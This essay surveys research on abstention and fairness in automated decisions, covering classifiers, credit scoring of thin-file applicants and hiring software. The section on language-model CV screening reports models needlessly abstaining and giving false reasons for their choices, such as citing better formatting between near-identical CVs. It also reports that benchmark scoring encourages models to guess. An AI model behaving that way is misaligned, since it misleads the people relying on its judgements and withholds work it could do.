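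If a lender raises its confidence threshold to just above 50 per cent, it first discards predictions with margins near zero, about half of which are wrong. To match the reference, a group with more errors needs proportionately more of these borderline predictions. In the table of bell curves, the 60 per cent group has 2.5 times the error rate of the 84 per cent group but only 1.6 times as many borderline predictions per person. The rest of its extra errors have margins further from zero, so a small rise in the threshold doesn't remove them.

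Jones and colleagues proved that the larger the initial gap in error rates, the harder this condition is to meet. If two groups' margins have the same bell-like shape but one is shifted to the left, the shifted group cannot outperform the reference at any threshold. The X-ray data came close to this pattern.

They then started with models that were about equally accurate for every group, trained using group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Abstaining now improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, at about the same rate as the reference, though small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The training had also made the groups' margin distributions much more alike, which equal accuracy alone doesn't guarantee. Group DRO requires group labels for the training data, which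 a lender may not have for the people described in the previous section.

### Predicting medical costs

The same problem can occur when a model predicts an amount instead of a category. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted patients' yearly medical expenses from details such as age, body mass index and number of children. Their data covered 662 women and 338 men. The model abstained when it expected the true expenses to vary widely around its prediction. As it abstained more, its error fell for women but rose for men.

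Shah and colleagues explain this with an artificial example, which can be adapted to lending. Suppose a lender predicts income, and income becomes less predictable with age for nine applicants in ten but more predictable for the tenth. A model trained on everyone mostly learns the majority's pattern, so its predictions are most confident for young people. When the lender demands more certainty, the minority applicants it still decides on are disproportionately young, and among minority applicants, young people's incomes are the hardest to predict. In the artificial example, leaving the misleading feature out of the uncertainty measure reduced the error for both groups as coverage fell, but slightly lowered overall accuracy.

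A proposed standard called monotonic selective risk requires every group's error to fall whenever the model abstains more often. A system meets this standard if, given the features it uses, its predictions and its estimates of how much outcomes vary are both right for each group. That condition is stricter than calibration across the whole population.

The medical result is closer to insurance than anything in Jones and colleagues' study, but it is weak evidence. Shah and colleagues tested on a fifth of the records, which would include only about 70 men. The pattern also changed with the method and the data. Another type of neural network became less accurate for both sexes as it abstained more, and on data about crime in American communities, errors tended to fall for both groups.

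### Later tests on people and pictures

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about people in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*. They used American census data to predict who had a high income, and had the models abstain on roughly the least confident 20 per cent of cases. With a random forest, accuracy rose from 78 to 83 per cent. But the share of high earners wrongly labelled as low earners fell for white men and rose for the other groups. The gap between white men and black women widened to 40 percentage points. Two other types of model showed the same pattern, and gaps between racial groups also widened in a test on Wisconsin court records.

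Abstaining can raise a model's accuracy for a group while increasing the share of high earners it misses among those it still classifies. Suppose a group contains 100 high earners and the model recognises 50 of them, mostly with low confidence. If, after abstaining, it still classifies 20 of the 50 it recognised and 40 of the 50 it missed, the share missed rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Accuracy for the whole group can still improve if the model is confidently right about the group's many low earners. A lender that checked only each group's accuracy could therefore overlook the rising error rate among high earners.

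Predicting income is different from deciding whether to lend, and the census data do not record who repaid a loan. But the result suggests that the problem also occurs in datasets that were not chosen for their misleading cues.

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three newer models on Waterbirds, each of which classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. When the descriptions named only a waterbird or a landbird, each model was wrong about its worst group more than half the time, and that error rate rose as coverage fell. For one model, lowering the target coverage from 90 to 70 per cent raised the worst group's error rate from 73.0 to 78.6 per cent, while the overall error rate fell from 37.2 to 34.7 per cent. When the descriptions named 200 species, the worst group's error rate was below a third for every model and fell as coverage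 fell. Jones and colleagues' theorem would predict both results.

Even with the better descriptions, the worst group usually did worse than under the group-agnostic reference. At a target of 80 per cent coverage, one model's worst-group error rate was 28.1 per cent, compared with 22.7 per cent for the reference. On NICO++, a dataset of ordinary objects in six kinds of setting, the worst group showed no clear shortfall. An institution therefore cannot tell from these results whether abstention has widened the gaps in its own system.

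### Left undecided or confidently misjudged

A selective system can harm a group by leaving more of its members' cases undecided or by making confident mistakes about them. Suppose a lender decides 90 per cent of local applicants' cases and 50 per cent of recent migrants' cases, and 5 per cent of its decisions about each group are wrong. The migrants face more delays and requests for documents, but the lender's decisions about them are no more likely to be wrong. Another lender decides 80 per cent of cases in each group, but gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong for locals and 25 per cent for migrants. Comparing abstention rates would reveal the first lender's problem but not the second's. Jones and colleagues focused on accuracy and left to future work the question of whether it is fair to decide a larger share of cases in some groups than in others.

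Language models are a clear case of the first harm largely without the second. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted, and any request on which a model's confidence was below 0.9 went to a person. OpenAI's model correctly identified one request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English version cleared the threshold.

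Overall, that model handled 59 per cent of the English requests, 36 per cent of the Swahili ones and 27 per cent of the Javanese ones. All three models handled a smaller share of requests in every other language than in English, yet at most 8.2 per cent of the requests they handled in any language were wrong. Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the gap. When Yao and colleagues reweighted every language to the same share of correct answers, the share of requests handled was still about 7 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in the average language.

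The second harm appeared in a different task, judging how two sentences relate, where OpenAI's model was wrong in up to 29 per cent of the Urdu cases that cleared the same threshold. Speakers of the same language could therefore face long waits in one application and confident errors in another.

A screening system can harm small subgroups by abstaining on them more often or by making more confident mistakes about them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* argues that a confidence threshold may abstain on them most often, but does not measure this. In Jones and colleagues' data, the worst-performing groups were often the smallest, and they had a disproportionate number of confident mistakes.

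Narrowing the coverage gap between groups can increase errors. Sahoo and colleagues tried a different confidence score on Waterbirds, using the species descriptions. At 80 per cent coverage, the worst-covered group had been 13 to 22 points below the overall rate. The new score cut this gap to 4 to 6 points, but raised overall error among the decided cases by about 2 points. On NICO++, the same score raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it didn't narrow the coverage gap at all.

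Holding every group to the same error limit has the opposite drawback, because it can make a model abstain far more often. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) grouped exam-style questions by features such as difficulty. They set one threshold meant to keep the overall error rate below 10 per cent, but when the mix of questions changed, the error rate within a group exceeded that limit in up to 47 per cent of trials. Enforcing the limit for each group eliminated the violations for two models on one set of questions, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, one of the two models abstained on every question.

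Yao and colleagues found a similar drawback when they gave each language its own threshold, aiming for a 5 per cent error rate in all of them. Coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages. If a lender equalised error rates in this way, many more migrants than locals could end up waiting for a decision.

The institution's staff may also see only one of the two harms. If human review is the fallback, an applicant left undecided may get one. But the system automatically refuses a good borrower to whom the model gives a 0.97 chance of defaulting, and raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 would still not send her file to an analyst.

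## What happens to credit applicants who cannot be scored well?

Whether a loan applicant gets an instant answer depends first on what the lender can find out about her past borrowing. In the United States, the lender sends her name, address and usually her Social Security number to one or more of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each bureau searches for a matching file. If the file has enough in it, a formula turns it into a credit score, which the lender's software combines with details such as her income, her debts and the size of the loan. The software automatically approves or refuses clear cases, and the rest go through a further step, such as human review or a request for documents.

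Some applicants cannot be scored, either because the credit bureau has no file on them ("no record") or because their file does not meet the minimum requirements for a score ("unscored record"). An applicant whose thin file just meets the requirements gets a score that looks like everyone else's, although it is based on a few accounts or a short history.

The best-known requirements come from FICO, which produces the most widely used American scores. Its *Introduction to Credit Scoring* lists three: at least one account must be six months old, at least one must have been reported to the bureau in the past six months, and nothing in the file may indicate that its owner is dead. myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?* adds that a single account can be enough, but that sharing an account with someone reported dead can cause problems. A young man who got his first card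 four months ago and has paid every bill has no FICO score. Neither does a pensioner who closed her last account two years ago. The woman with files under two surnames would also have none if her newer file were four months old instead of eight and the bureau found only that one.

These fixed rules exclude all three before the scoring model can produce an uncertain estimate. Other companies set different rules, and some will score a person who has just opened a first account. Whether a file is "unscored" therefore depends on the formula as well as the file.

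### How many people have no score?

In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated that 11 per cent of American adults had no credit record in 2010. That was almost double the true figure, according to the bureau's own correction. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, gives these shares of the adult population:

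| | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Unscored, no recent activity | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Unscored, too little information | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The original sample of credit files omitted every file that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The CFPB estimates how many people have no record by subtracting the number of files from the number of adults in the census, so it counted people whose files were omitted as having no record. A smaller error lowered the first estimate, which counted files that contained only lenders' enquiries as records. Removing those files raised the estimated share of adults without a record from 11 to 12 per cent, and switching to a sample that included the omitted files then lowered it to 5.8 per cent.

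The correction only slightly lowered the share of adults without a score in 2010, from 19.3 to 18.5 per cent, but most of these people turned out to have a credit record. In 2020, 7.0 million adults had no record and about 25 million had a record but no score, so finding missing records would help only about a fifth of the people without a score.

The 2.7 per cent figure is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to duplicate files. The CFPB tries to remove duplicates, such as a file under a former surname, by discarding files that disappear within the next four years. If the remaining duplicates amounted to 1 per cent of the adult population, 9.6 million people would have no record instead of 7.0 million.

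*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit files to census and tax data and found that about 91 per cent of people had a file by age 30. This suggests that more people lack a file than the CFPB's figures indicate, but the two studies cover different people and years, and some files may not have been linked.

Less is known about who these people are. Kambara's correction gives no breakdown by age, race or income. Oliver Wyman's *Financial Inclusion and Access to Credit* reports that 40 per cent of people with no record are under 25 and that immigrants are over-represented, but it appears to rely on the uncorrected estimates. The pattern is still plausible, since nobody starts adult life with a credit history and migrants usually leave theirs behind. Bakker and colleagues found that the share of people with a file by 30 differed little by race,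 parents' income or hometown, but groups could still differ in how many of their files are too sparse or too old to score.

A lender that receives only the message "no score" cannot tell apart applicants with very different credit histories. In an undated article, FICO counts about 16.2 million people whose files are out of date. About 7.4 million of them, with a median age of 73, generally repaid well and then stopped borrowing. The other 8.8 million, with a median age of 43, generally lost access to credit after getting into financial difficulty. Another 2.5 million people opened an account too recently to have a score.

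### What happens to their applications?

The CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025) reports that eight large card issuers received about 116 million applications for general-purpose credit cards in 2024, of which about 26 million had no credit score. That is more than a fifth of applications, though only an eighth of adults had no score in 2020. Some people may have applied repeatedly after being turned down.

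The issuers approved 84 per cent of applications in the highest score band, 31 per cent in the near-prime band (just below the middle) and 13 per cent in the lowest. The report doesn't give a rate for applications without a score, but subtracting the other bands from the total implies that the issuers approved roughly one in six. Because of rounding, the true figure could be from about 7 to 27 per cent, all below the near-prime rate, so these issuers approved applicants with no score at a rate closer to that of applicants with bad scores. The figures don't show how many of the rest the issuers refused outright and how many gave up when asked for documents.

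Many people without a score also miss out on invitations to apply for credit cards. Card issuers use bureau data to select consumers who meet their criteria and invite them to apply. Issuers approved 74 per cent of the applications for general-purpose cards that followed an invitation. Applications that followed an invitation made up about 9 per cent of all applications, but less than 5 per cent of those from people with very low or unknown scores.

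### When the score is a weaker guide

An applicant whose thin file can be scored avoids these obstacles, but her score may predict repayment poorly. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this problem among American mortgage applicants in *How Costly is Noise?*. They used TransUnion files on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records and a marketing database. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a rival to FICO's score.

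Credit files do not record refusals, so Blattner and Nelson treated an applicant as rejected if a mortgage lender had checked her file and no new mortgage appeared in the following three quarters. This method also counts people who changed their minds as rejected.

Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, a problem researchers call selective labels. So Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years. Among approved applicants, 42 per cent of those who fell behind on another loan also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with about 4 per cent of the others. But the measure missed 65 per cent of the people who fell behind on their mortgages. The match was therefore looser than Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) suggests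 when it describes such loans as correlating "very closely" with mortgage default. The measure also leaves out the 9 per cent of rejected applicants who had no credit product, so the study covers few of the people with no record.

The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others, a difference of 7 per cent. It was 0.787 for low-income applicants and 0.868 for those with higher incomes, a difference of 9 per cent. The differences look larger when expressed as mistakes: the score ranked about 20 in 100 pairs of minority applicants the wrong way round, compared with 14 in 100 for other applicants.

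Blattner and Nelson then asked whether the gap came from the scoring formula or from the data. They trained new models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 details from each credit file. If the problem was a formula designed for the majority, training a separate model for each group should have narrowed the gap. With their most accurate type of model, the gap for minority applicants was 0.047 when one model covered everyone and 0.048 when each group had its own. It was 0.046 when they gave the two groups equal weight in training.

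The credit score was less accurate for people with few accounts, with an AUC of 0.72 for those with one or two and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Differences in file thickness, past defaults and mortgage history accounted for 46 per cent of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53 per cent for low-income applicants.

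Minority applicants were more likely than others to have a thin file with a serious past default (24 per cent compared with 11 per cent), but about as likely to have a thin file with no missed payments (about 14 per cent compared with 15 per cent). Much of the unexplained gap was among people with clean files, whose first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable. Adding records of payday loans did not reduce the gap.

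### What would equally precise scores change?

To estimate the effect on lending, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender that combines the credit score with everything else it knows, such as the applicant's debts and the size of the deposit. It extends the formula that Aigner and Cain used for job tests:

**estimate = (h₀ × group average + h₁ × score + h₂ × other information) / (h₀ + h₁ + h₂)**

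Here h₁ and h₂ are the precisions of the two sources, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of a source's error. The term h₀ is larger when people in the group differ less in their real risk. A noisy score has a small h₁, so it gets less weight.

If screening is useful, borrowers who only just qualify should be riskier than the average approved borrower. To test this, the researchers used a law under which regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in those areas before an examination, so the researchers used the extra loans to measure how often borrowers who only just qualify default. Among minority borrowers, 6.9 per cent of these marginal applicants defaulted, compared with 5.5 per cent of all those approved.

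Blattner and Nelson estimated from these and other figures that the score's typical error, measured by its standard deviation, was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They then simulated what would happen if the scores were equally precise for both groups.

| | Minority, actual precision | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, actual precision | Low-income, equal precision |
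|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Gap with comparison group | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Refusals that were mistakes | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Approvals that were mistakes | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

A mistake here is a decision that a lender would have made differently had it known each applicant's exact risk. Equal precision could cut the approval gap by about half, but only for minority applicants, a limit that the paper's summary leaves out. The gap for low-income applicants hardly changed because their scores were only about 1.2 times as noisy as those of higher-income applicants, which left less noise to remove.

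In another simulation relevant to referrals, the lender used only the credit score. The share of refusals that were mistakes rose from 9.7 to 14.0 per cent for minority applicants and doubled to 12.6 per cent for low-income ones. This suggests that looking beyond the score can prevent some good borrowers from being refused, though the simulation doesn't separate the effect of an analyst's judgement from that of routine checks on debts and deposits.

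The simulations rest on strong assumptions. True risk and errors in the score follow bell curves, lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and make the best use of that knowledge, and competition reduces lenders' profits to zero. The model also leaves out interest rates and assumes that the same people would apply. The evidence on marginal borrowers comes from refinancing loans in poorer areas and is weaker for low-income borrowers. The AUC results don't depend on any of this, so they are more reliable than the estimates of how many more people would get loans.

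### Could a better model close the gap?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, argue that machine learning could close much of the gap in accuracy between groups of consumers. They used Experian files from 2004 to 2015 to compare a widely used credit score with a model that combined a neural network and decision trees. With the new model, the AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy, rose from 0.802 to 0.881 for minority consumers, and the gap with everyone else fell from 0.062 to 0.029. For the poorest fifth, the AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.855. The conventional score was much less accurate on thin files than on thick ones, but the new model was almost equally accurate on both.

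The two studies tested different changes, although Albanesi and Vamossy present their result as contradicting Blattner and Nelson's. Blattner and Nelson mainly asked whether tailoring a model to each group would narrow the gap. Their best model was more accurate than VantageScore for everyone. It raised the AUC for minority applicants in the test sample from 0.774 to 0.840, above the 0.829 that VantageScore achieved for non-minority applicants. Better models helped people with poor data in both studies, but the gap shrank by about 15 per cent in Blattner and Nelson's test and by more than half in Albanesi and Vamossy's.

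The way each study identified minority consumers may explain part of the difference. In their main sample, Albanesi and Vamossy counted people as minority if they lived in a postcode area where more than half the residents were Black or Hispanic. The new model ranked these people one percentile higher than the conventional score did, but in a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was on record, it ranked minority borrowers about one percentile lower. Bakker and colleagues also found that using postcodes in place of recorded race can hide differences between groups. The results for young and low-income people don't have this weakness, and the improvement for them was larger.

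A more accurate score would matter most to people the current one puts in the wrong band. Albanesi and Vamossy's model moved 22 per cent of borrowers with subprime scores, the second-lowest of five bands, up to near-prime. Of the borrowers it moved, 17 per cent defaulted, compared with 44 per cent of all subprime borrowers. But the model needs a credit file, so it cannot help people who have none.

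Noise is also different from scores being too high or too low on average. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore of 650, 61 per cent of Black people and 47 per cent of white people fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years. They note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants. If Bakker and colleagues are right about the wider population, correcting the average would lower Black borrowers' scores, while making the scores more precise would help lenders identify the 39 per cent of Black people in this group who did not fall seriously behind.

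### The case for refusing to guess

FICO, which sells credit scores, defends its minimum requirements on the grounds that scores based on sparse or old data predict repayment less reliably. It also estimates that if it relaxed the rules, 94 per cent of the 8.8 million people who lost access to credit would score 620 or below, which would probably be too low to get a loan. It argues that lenders should look for evidence outside the credit file, such as phone bills or bank accounts. Its argument is slightly weakened because the 94 per cent estimate relies on the kind of score it calls less reliable. But FICO is probably right that issuing more scores would not by itself get many more of these people approved.

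Caution can protect borrowers too. Someone who takes a loan she can't repay may lose her savings or her home, and the default stays on her file. According to Stanford HAI's article, one or two missed payments do outsized damage to a thin file. They also make the borrower harder to assess later. In Blattner and Nelson's data, the score's AUC was 0.82 for people with no past default and 0.72 for those with a serious one. In their simulation, 14.1 per cent of approvals for minority applicants were mistakes, compared with 2.7 per cent for others, which suggests that noisy scores already lead to bad loans.

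The argument that refusal protects applicants is strongest when the lender has some reason to expect them to default. Refusal protects only those who would have defaulted. If 80 of 100 unscored applicants would repay, refusing them all spares 20 people a default and denies 80 a loan they could afford. Some of those refused may then borrow on worse terms. Bakker and colleagues found that groups with lower scores relied more on payday lenders and pawn shops. Most of the 7.4 million older people who simply stopped borrowing have good repayment records, so a lender has little reason to think that automatically refusing them for lack of a score protects them from default.

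## What happens to job applicants who do not fit the usual pattern?

When a credit bureau cannot score someone, the lender's software usually records this. Hiring software seldom has a similar label for applicants it cannot assess, and an unusual applicant can be excluded at several points without anyone deciding that she is unsuitable. Most large employers use an applicant tracking system to collect applications and move them through the stages of recruitment. Typically, software reads each CV, applies fixed filters, then scores and ranks the remaining applicants. A recruiter draws up a short list, usually from the top of the ranking.

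Suppose an accountant qualified abroad, took eight months off to care for her father, and applies for jobs with a two-column CV. She could be rejected at any stage of the screening.

| Stage | What happens to her | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the CV | The software runs the two columns together and loses her last job | Reading failure |
| Fixed filters | A rule removes everyone with a gap of more than six months | Fixed rule |
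| Scoring | The model has few examples of her qualification and gives her a middling score | Model uncertainty |
| Ranking | Eighty-nine applicants have higher scores | Competition for the top places |
| Short list | The recruiter finds enough good candidates before reaching her CV | Limited reading time |

Uncertainty about her enters only at the scoring stage, but the next two stages turn her middling score into a rejection.

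### Reading the CV

Before scoring a CV, many systems use a program called a parser to convert it to plain text and sort the text into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. The parser described in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) also removes personal information and puts every CV into a standard format. The scoring model then works from the parser's version. If the parser leaves out an accountant's most recent job, she appears to have been out of work for years, and the model may give her a low score with high confidence.

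*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) measured how much a CV's presentation affects its score when the qualifications stay the same. The researchers invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each CV: a bulleted original, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one in the polished style of AI writing, and one with the jumbled text that faulty document extraction produces. An automatic check removed any version that had changed the candidate's qualifications. Six small language models scored each CV on its own, and the researchers compared candidates' scores in pairs.

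Changing the presentation of both CVs in the same way altered the result in 28.5 to 45.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. When one candidate was stronger, the most accurate model put that candidate first in 78 per cent of pairs, yet its results changed in 30 per cent of comparisons. Chen and Xiao separated the effects of different changes for only one model. Jumbled text had the largest effect, altering 47 per cent of that model's results, while extra words altered 25 per cent.

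These changes included moves from a tie to a narrow lead as well as reversals. The models were small and are now old, so current ones may be steadier. But the test leaves out parsing errors. In real hiring, a parser may garble the accountant's CV and read her rivals' correctly, which would make matters worse for her.

### Fixed filters

A filter applies a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the applicant has a degree, so model uncertainty plays no part. The best-known evidence on such filters is *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. It describes hiring before language models were commonly used in recruitment.

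In January and February 2020, an online survey of 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with hiring at their companies, all of which had at least 50 employees. A second survey, in May and June, covered 8,720 current or former "hidden workers", the report's term for the long-term unemployed, part-time workers who could work full-time, and people outside the workforce who would work in the right circumstances.

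Among surveyed employers that used recruitment software to rank or filter applicants, 48 per cent said it filtered out applicants for middle-skill jobs who had employment gaps of more than six months. Such a filter treats a difficult pregnancy, a spouse's illness and a move to a new military posting alike. In the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage?*, Fuller says that half the companies in the United States have such a filter. That overstates the result, because only 63 per cent of the employers surveyed had recruitment software, so the 48 per cent amounts to roughly three in ten of all those surveyed.

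Keyword filters can exclude people with relevant experience who describe it in unusual words. Fuller gives the example of military veterans, who may describe their skills in terms that don't match the job advertisement. The software reads those terms correctly, so the rejection comes from the filter's rule rather than a reading error.

The report's most quoted figure, 88 per cent, describes employers, although some accounts apply it to workers. The survey asked executives whether their own hiring system filtered out people who could do the job but did not meet the exact criteria. For high-skill jobs, 88 per cent said yes, and for middle-skill jobs, 94 per cent did. The corresponding figures for workers were 92 and 87 per cent. "Yes" included "sometimes", so the 88 per cent includes executives who thought the system only occasionally lost a good candidate. It is not the share of qualified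 applicants whom employers reject.

The estimate of 27 million hidden workers in the United States needs similar care. Fuller and colleagues started with 12.3 million people in official labour statistics: 5.9 million who worked part-time for economic reasons, 1.2 million long-term unemployed and 5.2 million outside the workforce who wanted a job. They then added other part-time and inactive people, using the rates at which such people normally move into full-time work within a year, which raised the total to 21.6 million. Finally, they calculated how many more would move into full-time work if gender, family income, disability and caring duties did not hold anyone back, and reached 27.4 million.

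Of those 27.4 million people, 63 per cent already had part-time work. The estimate used no data on job applications or hiring software, so it doesn't show how many people a filter has rejected. The Harvard Gazette goes too far in saying that this group's applications usually go straight to the rejection pile.

Hidden workers reported an average of 25 applications over five years, which led to about five invitations to a further round and 1.7 full-time offers. Without figures for comparable applicants who had no gaps or missing credentials, it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to filters. The surveys also did not follow any application through an employer's software or check whether the people it rejected would have done the job well. The executives' answers are still useful because they were admitting flaws in their own systems.

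### How language models score an unusual CV

An applicant who gets past the filters receives a score, which some employers now produce with a language model. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine such models on pairs of CVs and allowed them to abstain. The researchers generated the CVs to fit 186 real job advertisements. In some pairs, one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other. In others, the two were equally qualified and differed only in wording and in hints about race and gender.

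The models abstained at the wrong times. When one candidate was clearly better, needless abstentions made up a median of 93 per cent of a model's errors. When the candidates were equal, most models still picked one in more than a tenth of cases. Some gave a false reason for the choice, such as better formatting when the two CVs had much the same format.

Models did worst when candidates' qualifications differed only slightly. When one qualification separated the candidates, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one about 90 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini about 55 per cent. In a smaller test on real CVs from an online forum, correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points and needless abstentions rose by ten. Messier CVs seem to make models abstain more, which would help an unusual applicant only if someone then read her CV. Castleman and colleagues note that many real systems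 do not allow the model to abstain, so it has to pick someone even when it has no good reason to.

The test also shows how easily missing information turns into a lower mark. To create a weaker candidate, the researchers deleted a required qualification from a CV, and they counted a model as correct if it preferred the fuller CV. That makes sense if the candidate lacks the qualification, but a real applicant may have it and not have mentioned it, and her CV would look the same. Alsayed's interview test distinguished between these two cases.

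*BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models with the claim that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as those without, and with the opposite claim. All ten leaned towards the favourable view. The paper reports finding no published study that directly established whether that view is true. These results do not show how the models would score two CVs that differed only by a gap, since a model can favour the general claim and still mark down a particular applicant.

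Direct evidence on foreign credentials is even scarcer. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) comes closest and covers 12 models, 40 job descriptions and four types of educational background. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on matched CVs with different names. Every model released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to three percentage points. This is good evidence about names, but the accountant's difficulty is that a model may be poor at judging what her diploma is worth.

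### Do models learn to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a model might judge such a diploma confidently instead of reporting that it cannot. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Developers who train their models to do well on these tests therefore encourage guessing.

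The paper also explains why models are especially prone to errors about rare facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should initially get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A little-known foreign diploma might cause the same kind of error, because it appears once or never in the training text but the model can still write a fluent assessment of it. This is an extrapolation, since Kalai and colleagues study factual questions with known answers, and nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

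The evidence from CV screening only partly supports the argument. Castleman and colleagues suspect that models choose arbitrarily between equal candidates because they were trained to give decisive answers. Yet the same models abstained too often when one candidate was better, which is the opposite of what a habit of guessing would produce. The models' instructions allowed them to abstain, which may have influenced their behaviour as much as their training did.

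The argument may apply better to employers than to models. According to Fuller in the Harvard Gazette, most companies reward recruiters for hiring quickly and cheaply, and do not judge them on whether the new employee becomes productive or stays. Checking an unfamiliar qualification takes time, while wrongly rejecting a good applicant does not affect the recruiter's results. Recruiters therefore have a reason to guess when they are unsure, like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, but they do best by rejecting the applicant.

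### Why nobody is marked "undecided"

According to Fuller and colleagues, a corporate job advertisement attracts about 250 applications, and companies typically interview four to six people. Suppose the software ranks the accountant 90th. The recruiter starts at the top of the list, finds five good candidates among the first 40 CVs and stops reading. The other 210 applications stay marked "received" until the job closes. Nobody has judged the accountant unsuitable. As with the top-ten list described earlier, the software did not abstain, but the result for her is the same as if it had abstained and nobody had contacted her.

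A lender that refers uncertain cases to its staff can count the referrals and see how long they wait. An employer that ranks applicants by score and reads only the top CVs has no similar record. An applicant whose CV goes unread may have a middling score because there is plenty of evidence that he is a middling accountant, or because there is too little evidence to judge him. To distinguish these cases, the employer would have to store a measure of uncertainty with each score and then check how many of the unread CVs had a high one.

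Some systems replace the ranking with a single cut-off, which hides uncertainty in much the same way. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software used online games to measure applicants' traits, such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. The software gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Some employers chose finer grades, but the standard version had no band for undecided cases.

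To build each model, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of suitable people and compared them with random profiles from its database. The score therefore measured how closely an applicant's play resembled that of existing staff. The model could give a low score, with high confidence, to someone who would do the job well in a different way.

A low score mattered because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 80 hours. When there are fewer applications, a low rank is less likely to rule an applicant out. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers short-listed 18 to 31 per cent of applicants from the bottom half of the ranking.

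### When many employers use the same tool

Cen and Raghavan worry that a popular algorithm could reject the same applicant every time, a concern also raised in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with ten excellent candidates who apply to three employers, each of which wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no job offers, but if the pairs do not overlap, everyone gets at least two. Each employer's error rate is 20 per cent in both cases, so these rates do not show whether anyone was rejected everywhere.

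The data in that study came from commercial tools for recognising speech, facial emotion and the sentiment of written reviews, and from medical images of skin, not from hiring. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' tools had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent. On the skin images, dermatologists agreed with one another even more than the models did, whether they were right or wrong, so human judgement did not remove the problem.

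Applicants can get the same result from different employers even when those employers use different screening products. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made individuals' outcomes more uniform across systems. Results were mixed for systems that adapted the same large general-purpose model, because they depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

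The pymetrics study provides direct evidence from hiring, covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Forty-two models served more than one company, so a person who applied to two companies that shared a model could receive the same score twice. Separate models also relied on many of the same games, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's later applications during that time.

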